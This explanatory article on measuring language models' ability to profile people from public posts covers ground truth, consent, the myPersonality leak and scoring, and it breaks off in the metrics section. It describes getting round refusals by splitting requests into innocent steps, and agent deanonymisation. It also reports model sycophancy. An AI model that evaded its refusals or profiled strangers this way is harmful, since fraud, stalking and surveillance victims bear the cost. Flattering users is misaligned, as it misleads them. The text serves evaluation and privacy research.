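# Measuring how well language models profile people from their public writing

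## What is profiling from public writing, and why test models for it?

Profiling means inferring characteristics of a particular person from data about them, which can include public writing such as forum comments, social media posts or product reviews. Detectives and forensic linguists have long done this by hand, and researchers in a field called author profiling have trained software to guess a few traits, mostly age and sex. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, needs no special training for this. Anyone can paste in a stranger's posts and ask it anything about that person.

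An invented post, of a kind common on advice forums, gives an idea of the task:

> Third winter on nights and I still can't sleep past noon. Missed parents' evening again because the ward was two short. Mum's carer left in October so that's me as well now. Has anyone actually got their money back from one of those trading apps? Need to know before I tell my husband.

The writer says outright that they work nights, have a husband, and have a mother who has lost her carer. A careful reader can infer more. "Parents' evening" and "carer" are British terms, so the writer almost certainly lives in the United Kingdom, with Ireland as the main alternative. A ward that is "two short" means hospital work. The best single guess at the job is nurse, with a probability of perhaps two in three, since healthcare assistants and doctors also work nights. The writer is very probably a woman, because most people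 with husbands are. A child at school and a mother who needs care suggest an age between thirty-five and fifty-five, a range wide enough to be a safe guess.

She never writes that she has lost money or that she is hiding the loss from her husband, but the last two sentences of the post can hardly be read any other way. A fraudster who sells fake "recovery" services to people who have already lost savings would not need to know anything else about her. The post contains almost no evidence of her politics. A guess based on how hospital staff tend to vote would probably do little better than one based on the national vote shares. Her personality is not much easier to infer. The post sounds anxious, but most people would sound anxious after that autumn, and a bad few months are different from a lasting trait.

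Each of these guesses is an attribute inference, a claim about one characteristic that the text does not state. The text supports some guesses far better than others, and a good profiler has to judge how strong that support is as well as guess correctly. Models can already make the easy inferences. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 placed a commenter in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a local traffic manoeuvre.

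### Inference and its neighbours

The capability being measured is attribute inference. It is easy to confuse with recognition, deanonymisation and compiling files on people, and each of these can spoil the measurement.

Recognition happens when a model identifies a writer from its training data. Given three paragraphs by a famous columnist, a model may answer "votes Labour" because it remembers the columnist, even if nothing in the paragraphs suggests it. Models can also know about people who aren't famous. PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026) describes research at TU Berlin and Columbia University in which popular models produced accurate personal details about everyday users from their names. As Staab and colleagues point out, this kind of memory is limited to what is in the training data, whereas a model can make inferences from any text it is given.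 A high score on the posts of politicians and journalists may therefore be poor evidence of how well the same model would profile a writer it doesn't know.

Deanonymisation is finding out who is behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) break it into two steps, building a profile of the writer from the posts and then matching the profile to a known person. One of their tests used 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names and links from the material and gave the rest to an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as web search. It named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the others. People who link to their real names are not hiding, and the researchers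 warn that they are easier to find than most.

One reason to study attribute inference is that it is the first half of that procedure. Identifying someone can also reveal their attributes. A model that has found the woman's name can look up her job, and a researcher who sees only the word "nurse" in the output will credit the model with inferring her job from her post.

Compiling a file means gathering facts about someone from many sources and joining them. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts personal information into three tiers by how hard it is to get: facts that a keyword search finds, facts that a single text implies, and facts that no single source contains. In an example of the last tier, a student posts a screenshot of a conference's acceptance email, with the details blacked out, and calls it a first paper. In another post, the student praises the food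 near campus, and the platform displays the city, which has only one university. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with authors and affiliations. Someone can then find the student's name by searching that list for a first author from that university.

AI agents are now good at profiling people. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on consenting volunteers and found that they matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. But an agent could have inferred a correct answer from someone's writing or found it elsewhere, such as on a staff page or in a relative's wedding photographs. Measuring how well a model infers facts about people from their writing therefore requires removing the other sources, or at least recording which source the model used.

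### What a model can do and what it will do

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something harmful if someone tried to use it that way. AI developers run such tests for help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks, and the results can bear on whether they release a model. Profiling has had less attention. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an agenda for AI safety research, lists capabilities that evaluators should probe, including psychological manipulation and deception, but not profiling. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers always to assess four risks, of which harmful manipulation is the closest to profiling. Profiling is plausibly part of that risk, since knowing someone's weak point makes them easier to manipulate.

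A test for profiling works roughly like this. Evaluators collect writing by people whose characteristics they know. They have the model guess these characteristics, using the best instructions and tools they can devise, and score the guesses. Then they find out what a person could have learned from the same writing without the model. The difference is the uplift. It matters because a model that only tells people what any reader would notice adds little danger, unless it does so much faster or more cheaply.

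All of this concerns capability, not propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes *capability* as what a system can do and *propensity* as what it tends to do. If someone gives a chatbot the hospital post and asks what the writer is ashamed of, the chatbot may decline. That reflects its propensities and doesn't show whether the model could have answered. More broadly, *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of what models would do if given dangerous tools, found that a model's general capability had little to do with how safely it behaved under pressure.

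Researchers can unintentionally confuse a model's inability to identify someone with its refusal to do so. When Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on interview transcripts from 33 scientists, it offered a name for 11 of them. The other 22 runs ended in what they count together as "refusals or abstentions". An abstention suggests that the agent could not find the person, but a refusal doesn't, and the agent might give a name if prompted differently. A test that scores refusals as wrong answers will therefore underestimate the ability of a model that often refuses.

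It makes sense to put capability first when testing models for profiling, because refusals have been rare and are easy to get round. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built AutoProfiler, a system that works through a pseudonymous user's posts in batches and assembles a profile. They counted how often the underlying models flagged its requests as unsafe. Four of the six models, including GPT-5, never did. The most cautious, Gemini 1.5, flagged 8.4 per cent, and even then a user could receive an answer. Most of those models are old by now, and newer ones may well refuse more. But a user can avoid refusals by dividing the work into steps that look innocent, such as summarising comments, listing the places they mention and suggesting a likely occupation. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine can usually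 remove the refusals altogether.

Evaluators therefore try to test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which do not refuse requests, and to give them tools. Even so, Singapore AISI notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on what the model could do. A poor profile may mean that the model cannot profile people, or that testers did not prompt it well.

Propensity still matters, because a jealous former partner with a phone and a free chatbot is unlikely to set up an open-weight model, and a refusal may be enough to stop them. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's account of its risk testing, argues for measuring both capability and propensity. CSET likewise reads the European code as requiring developers to consider propensities and "affordances", roughly what a model's surroundings let it do, as well as capabilities. Access to a search engine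 is an important affordance for profiling.

### Who would misuse a profile, and what they need from it

A fraudster needs to know a victim's weakness and have a way to message them, but doesn't need their name. Du and colleagues cite "pig butchering", a scam in which the criminal befriends or romances the victim for weeks before proposing a fake investment. Signs of loneliness, money worries or an unusual hobby would let the scammer pose as the kind of friend the victim lacks. They describe sexual predators similarly using profiles to find children who write about isolation, low self-esteem or trouble at home. Both kinds of offender choose from a large pool and can be wrong often, since a failed approach means only an unanswered message. They want a model to rank people by how promising they look as targets.

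A stalker has one target and often already knows that person's name, but may be looking for their pseudonymous account, street, working hours or new partner. A model can help the stalker even if its first guess is wrong, because an obsessed person will check ten leads by hand and needs only one to be right.

Political campaigns want to know which party people favour, which issues matter to them and whether they are open to persuasion, and they want to know this about large numbers of people at once. Sending a leaflet to the wrong house wastes only pennies, so a model that is modestly better than chance could be worth paying for if the campaign can connect accounts to voters. Much of this is ordinary campaigning, but it becomes misuse when the campaign uses things that people never chose to reveal, such as a health condition or a fear.

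Employers who profile applicants start with the name on the application. Chen and colleagues list headhunting firms that screen candidates in bulk among the likely users of automated profiling, along with online shops and social platforms that want to add to their customer data. An employer might ask about temperament or, less defensibly, about illness, plans for children or sympathy for unions. Nobody corrects the errors, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected and the firm never sees how they would have performed. A bad profiler can do as much harm in hiring as a good one, so a low test score is not reassuring if employers believe the output anyway.

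Governments that want to watch their critics need to link political attitudes to names across whole populations. A wrong guess can harm someone who did nothing. Paleka and colleagues argue that, without legal limits, AI agents give governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. Some of that power would not depend on accuracy, because people are likely to write less if they believe an official may be reading their old posts.

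These users want such different things that no single accuracy figure can describe the danger to all their targets. Other people have good reasons to profile. Du and colleagues suggest that their system could warn users about what their posts give away and help criminal investigators narrow down a list of suspects. Social scientists estimate the opinions of groups from public posts, and companies study their own reviews. A model usually can't distinguish these requests from harmful ones, because the woman from the hospital, checking what her posts reveal, would paste in the same text and ask the same question as the man who hopes to rob her.

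### Practical obscurity and the price of a profile

Her post would have been just as public twenty years ago, but she would have been protected because hardly anyone had a reason to spend an evening looking into her. American lawyers call this protection practical obscurity, the privacy people have because finding and joining scattered public facts takes too much work. Courts have taken it seriously. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2014 case in which the European Court of Justice ordered Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, reasoning that a search engine's power to aggregate can intrude on privacy even when every source is public. In the United States, courts have treated the long-term collection of someone's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment, even when each movement was visible on its own. Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory.

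Language models threaten this protection mainly by making the work cheap. Du and colleagues timed themselves at about an hour to profile one Twitter user by hand, which they price at 30 dollars. Their system took around 30 seconds and cost 59 cents at OpenAI's June 2024 prices. Profiling a hundred thousand accounts would therefore cost 59,000 dollars with the system, compared with three million dollars and some fifty years of one person's full-time work by hand. The manual figures come from a few researchers who are not professional investigators, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but other estimates are of the same order. Staab and colleagues put the saving at a factor of a hundred, and Chen and colleagues report compiling a detailed file from web sources in ten minutes for under three dollars, starting from little more than a name and an affiliation.

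Lermen and colleagues argue that models pick up the same signals as a skilled investigator for less money, not necessarily that they find anything the investigator would miss. This is convincing for facts such as city and occupation, and the invented post supports it, since an attentive person could make every inference drawn from it. But the evidence is less decisive than it looks, because when human annotators write the answer key, as they did for Staab and colleagues, a model can agree with them but can rarely be shown to read better. Even there, the model sometimes inferred from the text alone what the annotators had needed further information to work out. For personality, it is not obvious that a skilled human reader gets the answer right, so imitating one for less money might be worth little, and a model could in principle do better.

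If language models mainly make profiling cheaper, they help some misusers far more than others. A stalker with one target and free evenings could already do much of this work without a model, but a fraudster choosing among a hundred thousand strangers or a ministry that wanted a page on every critic could not. For misusers like these, tests should measure how many usable profiles a given sum of money buys with and without the model.

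## Where do the true answers come from, and who consented?

To count usable profiles, evaluators need ground truth, the correct answers against which they score a model's guesses. This is hard to get for strangers on the internet. Some researchers guess the answers themselves, or take them from what people say and where they post. Others invent the writers. Others ask real people, either to fill in a questionnaire or to grade a profile of themselves. It is easier not to ask, but unless the writers are invented, this uses people who never agreed to take part. Studies that do ask can include only the people who say yes.

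### Guesses by human readers

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of language models at attribute inference. They started with over a billion Reddit comments from 2012 to early 2016 and kept those from 381 subreddits (forums) where people seemed likely to reveal personal information. GPT-4, which they later tested, helped choose the subreddits. From the remaining 1.6 million users, the researchers drew profiles at random and ended up with 520 people and 5,814 comments, about eleven each.

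Two annotators from the team spent a week reading the users' Reddit comments. They tried to fill in eight attributes for each person and rated every answer from one to five for certainty and difficulty. Difficulty one meant the user had stated the fact. At difficulty three, the annotator had to think a little, for example to work out an age from a remark about finishing high school five years ago. At four and five, the annotators could use a search engine, for example to find a street corner in Portland. For all comments, the annotators could also see the subreddit, which the models were not given.

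The models received the comments with their dates, reasoned step by step and gave three guesses for each attribute. The researchers scored them on the 1,066 labels that the annotators were at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4 did best of the nine models, matching 85.5 per cent of the labels with its first guess and 95.2 per cent with any of its three. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 matched 51 per cent with its first guess, and the largest matched 66 per cent. GPT-4 processed the whole set in 27.5 minutes for about 20 dollars. The annotators took 112 hours, which comes to roughly 2,250 dollars at 20 dollars an hour.

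| Attribute | People with a confident label (of 520) | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The middle column matters as much as the last one. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the annotators were confident about only a quarter of them. GPT-4's accuracy on the rest is unknown. If a model could infer people's incomes from the way they write about holidays, and no human reader could, this test would not detect that ability, because its labels are limited to what humans could guess.

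Most of the labels didn't take much inference either. Of the 1,184 that the annotators wrote down before dropping the doubtful ones, 311 were at difficulty one and 561 were at difficulty two, where a phrase like "my wife and I" is enough to give the answer. Only 23 were at difficulty five. Staab and colleagues also ran a harder test, using a commercial anonymiser to blank out places, names, dates and numbers in the comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 per cent to 55, so it could still place more than half of these people from what remained, such as regional slang. The lower figure is probably the better measure of inference.

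Annotators also make mistakes. When a second person labelled about a quarter of the data, the two annotators agreed on 222 of the 246 labels they both felt sure of. On those 222, GPT-4's first guess was right 92.7 per cent of the time. The agreed cases may just have been easier, but some of the model's apparent errors were probably the annotators' own. Mistakes that annotators and models share are more worrying. If the tired parent in the invented hospital post is a man with a husband, the annotator and the model will both answer "female", and the test will count the model as correct. A second annotator wouldn't help, since they would probably make the same assumption.

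The researchers did check whether the models had memorised the comments. They gave the models the openings of 720 of the longer comments and asked for the exact continuation. The only close matches were text such as web addresses, old jokes and a paragraph of law. They also tested GPT-4 on tweets from an author-profiling competition, whose labels they hadn't made themselves. It identified the writer's sex 90.2 per cent of the time. The best competition entry, trained for that one task, had reached 82.2 per cent on a different sample.

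None of the 520 Reddit users had volunteered. To protect them, Staab and colleagues did all the labelling themselves and kept the profiles private. As a result, nobody else can check the labels or test newer models on the same people.

### What people say and where they post

A researcher can avoid guessing by looking for people who state the fact themselves. If someone writes "I'm a nurse", the researcher records the job, deletes the sentence and asks the model to infer the job from the rest of the person's writing. The label then comes from the person who knows best, and it can cover facts no reader would have guessed.

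What people say about themselves can be a joke or go out of date. The Reddit annotators needed rules for a user who was 17 in 2012 and 19 in 2014, and for a factory worker who had moved to an office. Deleting these statements before the test is also harder than it sounds, because someone who mentions their job once tends to mention it again, and if a single "as a nurse" remains, the model can read the answer instead of inferring it. A deeper problem is that people who disclose a characteristic differ from people who keep quiet about it. A man who has written openly about his depression has probably left other traces of it, so a good result on him is weak evidence about a man who hides his depression and could be blackmailed over it.

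Labelling people by the forums they post in takes even less work, since a researcher doesn't have to read the posts. Staab and colleagues made limited use of this method, as their annotators needed the subreddit's name, such as that of the Houston forum, for only 51 labels. Some people who post in a city's forum have moved away or are planning a visit, so the label is wrong for them. The method fails badly when people join a forum to argue with its members, which matters because some studies of political attitudes take their labels from partisan subreddits. And if the test text comes from the same forum as the label, a model can score well by recognising the topic. Evaluators who use this method should at least take the label from one forum and the text from another.

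Neither method involves asking anyone. Researchers sometimes consider posts acceptable to use if they are public or visible to a large group, and institutions have approved this. *Beyond the EULA* (2017) recounts how a Harvard team in 2006 had research assistants at the same university copy the Facebook profiles of a whole cohort of undergraduates, and later released the data with the names removed. The ethics board and Facebook had both given permission, but the students didn't know.

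### Invented writers

*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduces SynthPAI, a substitute for the private Reddit data that needs no one's consent because the people in it are invented. The researchers had GPT-4 write 300 personas, each with a writing style and values for the same eight attributes. Agents playing these personas then wrote 7,823 comments on one another's threads, under instructions to reflect the persona strongly without stating the attributes outright. GPT-4 marked what a reader could infer from each comment, a human corrected the marks, and the researchers kept the 1,110 answers where the human's guess matched the persona.

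Because the true answers were set before anyone guessed, the exercise also gave a rare measurement of how accurate human guesses are. The human labels matched the personas 83 per cent of the time, while the two Reddit annotators had agreed with each other about 90 per cent of the time. The figures come from different data, so the comparison is loose, but higher agreement than accuracy is what one would expect if readers share mistakes.

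Synthetic people seem harder to profile than real ones. GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on them, and other models also scored about ten points lower than on the Reddit profiles, though the models ranked in the same order. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute this to real people's tendency to blurt things out, sometimes giving their location, age and income in a single post. But the synthetic writers revealed more in total. Usable answers remained for 46 per cent of their attributes, compared with a quarter for the Reddit users, although the synthetic writers also had more than twice as many comments each.

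Forty people who tried to tell the synthetic comments from real ones were right 51.9 per cent of the time, so individual comments look authentic. That doesn't establish that a real person with those attributes would have written them. When GPT-4 writes as a taxi driver in Munich, it relies on patterns in its training text, and another model trained on similar text can easily infer the attributes from them. For a location, those patterns largely reflect facts about dishes, landmarks and weather. The problem would be greater for personality and politics, which SynthPAI doesn't cover, because the comments of an anxious person or a conservative would be based largely on stereotypes. A high score would then show only that the two models share those stereotypes. SynthPAI is a good tool for ranking models and trying out anonymisers, but its absolute scores don't carry over to real people.

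### Asking the people themselves

There is no public record of people's personalities to check a guess against, so researchers use questionnaires. In a common one, the IPIP-50, people rate how well fifty statements describe them, ten for each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) lists the familiar weaknesses: people give answers that make them look good, they get tired, and the questions miss how behaviour changes from one setting to another. Someone who is calm at work and angry online gets a single score for agreeableness, so a model that has seen only their online behaviour may describe it correctly and still lose marks. Asking people directly works better for voting, though some misremember or would rather not say.

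Instead of using a questionnaire, researchers can show people the model's profile of them and ask whether it is right. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, did this with 38 American students who had used a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. These conversations were private, but the method would also work with public writing. Two models each read a student's conversations and wrote a paragraph of up to 100 words on the student's politics and another on their personality. By the students' ratings, GPT-4.1 Mini understood the politics of 71 per cent of them somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 the politics of 45 per cent. The students rated the personality profiles higher, and the models declined to guess personality much less often than politics.

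Such ratings are vulnerable to the Barnum effect, people's readiness to accept a vague description as an accurate account of themselves in particular. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then gave each one what looked like an individual result. They had all received the same text, taken largely from an astrology book, which described them, among other things, as wanting to be liked and tending to be self-critical. On average, they rated its accuracy at more than four out of five.

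A language model is well suited to producing this kind of text. "You avoid conflict but stand up for what matters to you" fits nearly everyone and is pleasant to hear. Jain and colleagues mainly studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree. They gave the models stories in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Without any conversation history, GPT-4.1 Mini suggested no fault in 73 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 36 per cent. GPT-4.1 Mini, the more flattering model, also scored higher for understanding people's politics. That pattern is uncomfortable, but two models are too few to draw a conclusion from.

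Jain and colleagues suggest that the personality ratings were higher because everyday questions to a chatbot reveal more about temperament than about politics. This may be true, but the Barnum effect would give the same result, since a vague paragraph about someone's character is hard to reject, whereas people know how they vote. Even the political ratings are hard to interpret without a baseline. Of the 38 students, 27 called themselves moderate, liberal or very liberal. A paragraph describing a "moderate with some liberal leanings" might have struck all 27 of them, or 71 per cent of the students, as somewhat accurate.

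Some evidence suggests the ratings were meaningful. When students judged that a model had understood their politics, they also rated its later explanations of political topics as closer to their own views. But the same students made both judgements, so a student who rates generously would give higher scores on both.

A better control is a line-up. Each volunteer sees four profiles, one of their own and three that the model wrote about other volunteers, and picks the one that fits best. If the profiles are vague enough to fit everyone, about a quarter of the picks will be right by chance. With 38 volunteers, that means nine or ten correct picks, and chance would produce sixteen or more less than one time in fifty. The other three profiles should come from people of similar age, sex and background, or a student could pick the right profile just because it is the only one about a student. Evaluators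 also need to remove giveaway details. For example, a volunteer could recognise a profile of their temperament because it mentions their greenhouse experiment.

Line-ups show that a profile is distinctive, but a distinctive profile can still be wrong in places. As a second control, volunteers rate two profiles without knowing which is which, one based on their writing and one that the model wrote knowing only their age, sex and occupation. The difference between the ratings shows how much the writing added. Jain and colleagues made a similar comparison for the political explanations, showing students two versions in random order, but relied on plain ratings for the profiles. Self-grading is safer when the profile consists of checkable facts, as when volunteers grade a dossier that a search agent has compiled about them.

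### What became of the myPersonality donors

The best-known attempt to collect posts and questionnaires from the same willing people began as a student project in 2007, when David Stillwell put a personality test on Facebook, intending it for about 50 friends. It spread to friends of friends, and about six million people had taken it by the time the app closed in 2012. According to Stillwell and Kosinski on the *myPersonality Project website* (2015), users received their scores whether or not they donated their Facebook data. To donate, they had to agree to a consent statement and then confirm in a window that Facebook displayed. About 40 per cent of users did so. The app did not collect data from their friends' profiles.

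This was a careful way of asking, and it compares well with the Harvard study of the year before. The problems began when Stillwell and his colleague Michal Kosinski shared the data, with names removed, with other academics. More than 280 people at nearly 150 institutions gained access, according to SC Media's *Intimate data from 3 million Facebook myPersonality app users left exposed*. One of them put the login details in a file for students on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone could find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Data on 3.1 Million Facebook Users Exposed Through App*, which draws on an investigation by New Scientist, reports that the details stayed there for four years. They gave access to the personality scores of 3.1 million people and the status updates of over 150,000, along with enough information about age, gender and relationships to make many of them easy to identify.

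Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing the data in April 2018 and describe the leak as the only one in nine years of collaborations. Facebook banned the app that August. Writing for the company in *An Update on Our App Investigation*, Archibong (2018) said that myPersonality had refused an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place". Fortune (2018) reported Stillwell's reply that Facebook had been unable to say which of its terms he had broken. He and Kosinski maintain that they never shared data for a commercial purpose. The university's Psychometrics Centre put the number of people who consented at 2.4 million, while Facebook put it at about four million.

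A fragment of the data is still in use. In 2013 the organisers of a research workshop released the status updates and Big Five scores of 250 users, and *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) found this to be the most reused dataset among the papers it reviewed. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) takes its test subjects from a copy on GitHub. These people agreed to psychological research before any chatbot could read their updates and describe their characters, and they can't realistically withdraw from copies that anyone may have downloaded. According to the University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre's *Statement on politics*, "Nobody should have predictions made about them without their prior informed consent", and it is hard to see how a click from before 2013 could count as informed consent to this. The fragment is also a poor test now, because its posts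 and scores have been on the public web for years and a model may have been trained on them.

### A study built on consent

A better study would maintain participants' consent until their data are deleted. It would start with recruitment, which is expensive. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment on social media feeds that asked people to install a browser extension, had to contact more than 250,000 people and spend over 400,000 dollars to get 9,386 participants. A profiling test can work with hundreds of participants, but they have to vary in the traits the model will guess. For this reason, Jain and colleagues chose whom to invite partly by gender and politics.

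The consent form should then state plainly what the model will be used to infer and include a sample profile of an invented person. Volunteers should be able to accept some parts and refuse others. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) describes a Swiss experiment in which some people deciding whether to donate their data could choose how much to give, what it could be used for, and where and how long the researchers would keep it. In a profiling study, someone might allow guesses about their political party but not about their mental health. This respects people's wishes but makes the data less representative, since the people who refuse a part will be those with something to hide about it.

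Volunteers fill in the questionnaires next, before they see anything a model has written about them. Otherwise a plausible profile could influence the answers used to score the model. Splitting the questions over two sittings limits fatigue.

Another source is data donation, in which people knowingly hand over their own posts. Most would download their archive from the platform, and a small program on their own computer can remove what the study doesn't need before they share anything. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) warns that donated archives may hold private conversations and information about people who are not taking part. A simple rule is to keep only what the volunteer wrote in public. Facebook's interface imposed a similar limit on an earlier study of consent in health research, *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social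 media data* (2019), by releasing only data that the participant had created.

This rule doesn't fully protect third parties. The woman on night shifts wrote every word of her post, but it also reveals that her mother has lost a carer and that her husband doesn't know about the money, and neither of them signed a consent form. Evaluators could delete all mention of family, but this would remove much of the evidence a real fraudster would use, so the test would underestimate how much a fraudster could infer. A reasonable compromise is to leave such passages in, instruct the model to infer nothing about anyone but the writer, and discard any inferences it still makes about others. Very sensitive passages about an identifiable relative or a child should still be deleted.

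The usual survey rules for withdrawal don't work for public posts. The consent form in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), an unrelated survey, lets people withdraw only until data collection ends, because after that the researchers no longer know whose answers are whose. This makes sense for an anonymous survey, but public posts never become anonymous, because anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the account. Evaluators should therefore keep a separate list linking volunteers to their data, remove anyone who asks at any stage, and delete everything on a date fixed in advance.

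Researchers who collect this data should also avoid handing out copies, which is what undid myPersonality. Other researchers couldn't rerun the test themselves, but one institution could hold the data, run each new model on it and publish only the scores. This would also keep the answers out of training data. If a model is available only through its developer's servers, the posts have to be sent to that company, and the consent form has to tell volunteers so.

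### Who says yes

Even a well-designed study collects data only on people who join it. Over 500 people filled in the screening survey for Jain and colleagues, who invited 80 of them. Fifty enrolled, and after dropouts and failed attention checks 38 were left, all students who used chatbots often. The myPersonality donors came through chains of friends and had chosen to spend time on a personality quiz, a choice that itself reflects personality.

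Willingness to donate also varies with things that affect how easily a model can profile someone. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* summarises evidence that people who trust researchers are more likely to donate successfully, and that TikTok users are less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. In *Donate or Create?* (2025), researchers asked some people for real social media posts and others for invented ones. Many more declined when asked for real posts, often citing privacy. People asked for real posts about a particular emotion finished most often when it was joy, partly because they couldn't find suitable posts about other emotions.

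The bias could go either way. Trusting people who post freely are probably easier to profile than the average user, so a sample with too many of them would make a model look more dangerous than it is. But people with debts, an illness or an abusive partner have good reasons to refuse, and without them a test for exploitable vulnerabilities will have few to find. Evaluators can recruit to quotas or weight the results for politics and age, but weighting for caution is harder because no census records how guarded people are online. They could check for bias by comparing the posts of people who agreed with the posts of people who refused, but that would mean profiling people who had just refused. Asking those people for a reason and one or two facts about themselves is less informative but defensible.

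### Can volunteers know what they are agreeing to?

Informed consent assumes that people have some idea of what their posts reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well 240 American adults could judge what a text reveals. Each read four short texts from SynthPAI and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight attributes. According to the answer key, each text gave away exactly one. Participants spotted it 48 per cent of the time on average, compared with 40 per cent for someone choosing at random among the five ratings. They did best with location, at 67 per cent, and worst with occupation, at 21 per cent. Only 8 per cent got all four texts right.

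If anything, "a little better than chance" overstates how well participants did. The rating scale had a neutral middle option that always counted as a miss, and a person who ignored it and tossed a coin between "likely" and "unlikely" would have averaged 50 per cent. Some of the misses, though, are due to the answer key. One text reads, in part, "Turning 30 was chill for me", and then mentions driving people around. The key lists the inferable attribute as occupation (taxi driver), but a participant could reasonably answer that the text reveals the writer's age, and participants picked age most often for the occupation texts. The texts were also synthetic and not the participants' own. People may be better at judging their own posts, or they may be worse, because what they know about themselves makes it hard to see what a stranger could work out.

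The next part of the survey is less open to these doubts. Wang and colleagues told participants which attribute had leaked and asked them to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer it. The participants succeeded 28 per cent of the time. They mostly rephrased the sentence and left the clue in place. ChatGPT succeeded half the time on the same task.

This undermines a common safeguard in data donation, letting people review their posts and remove any they would rather not share. Jain and colleagues offered this option, and their 38 participants deleted 14 of about 3,400 messages. The participants were probably looking for messages that stated something private and saw no reason to delete those that only implied it, though the remaining messages may have been harmless.

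Evaluators could instead ask for consent twice. After volunteers first agree, the evaluators run the model and privately show each person what it inferred. After seeing this, the volunteer decides whether the result may stay in the study. Some will withdraw, and they will tend to be those the model profiled most accurately, so the final scores will be too low. But the evaluators can report how many people withdrew then without keeping any other information about them.

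## How should a profile be scored?

Suppose 100 volunteers join a test, and 20 of them tell the evaluators that they are hiding a debt from their family. A model reads everyone's public posts and flags 25 people as probably hiding one. It correctly flags 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 others. Whether this is a good result depends on the measure and on how well someone could have guessed without the model.

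### Yes-or-no guesses

Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right. The model correctly flagged 15 debtors and correctly left 70 other people unflagged, so its accuracy is 85 per cent. A program that answered "no debt" every time, without reading anything, would score 80 per cent.

Precision is the share of positive guesses that are right, here 15 of 25, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of true cases that the test finds, here 15 of 20, or 75 per cent. Flagging more people usually raises recall and lowers precision. F1 combines the two in one number:

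F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 67 per cent. A plain average of precision and recall would be simpler, but it would reward a model for flagging everybody. Flagging everybody gives a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 20 per cent, which average 60 per cent, while F1 is only 33 per cent.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but few people who misuse profiling would. A blackmailer who spends weeks on each victim needs precision, because false leads waste that time. A ministry that wants a file on every critic cares more about recall. Evaluators should report both precision and recall, and use F1 only as a convenient way to rank models.

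Studies should also report recall separately for each possible answer. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four small open models decide whether each Big Five trait was present in a text. They found that overall accuracy and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") both hid a strong tendency to favour one answer. One of their datasets was the surviving fragment of myPersonality, where 176 of 250 users count as high in openness. A model that called everyone open would be correct for about 70 per cent of them, but its recall would be 100 per cent for the open users and zero for the rest.

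### Scores on a scale

Personality and political leaning are matters of degree, so researchers usually have the model give each person a score and then correlate the scores with the questionnaire results. A correlation, written r, is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. If four volunteers score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for neuroticism and the model guesses 2, 1, 4 and 3, the correlation is 0.6. It would still be 0.6 if the model had guessed one point higher for everyone, because a constant error doesn't affect correlation.

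Some studies instead report how close the guesses are to people's actual scores, which can be very misleading. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) gave GPT-4o the tweets of 294 people and compared its trait scores with the people's self-ratings. For openness, the guesses scored 0.76 on a closeness measure where 1 is perfect, yet their correlation with the self-ratings was −0.04. Nearly everyone in the sample had rated themselves as fairly open, so a guess of "fairly open" was rarely far off. The spread of the self-ratings implies that guessing the sample average for everyone would have scored about 0.85, better than the model.

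Correlations are hard to picture, but they convert into odds. Take two people at random and ask which of them is more neurotic. If both sets of scores follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the model puts the two in the right order is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

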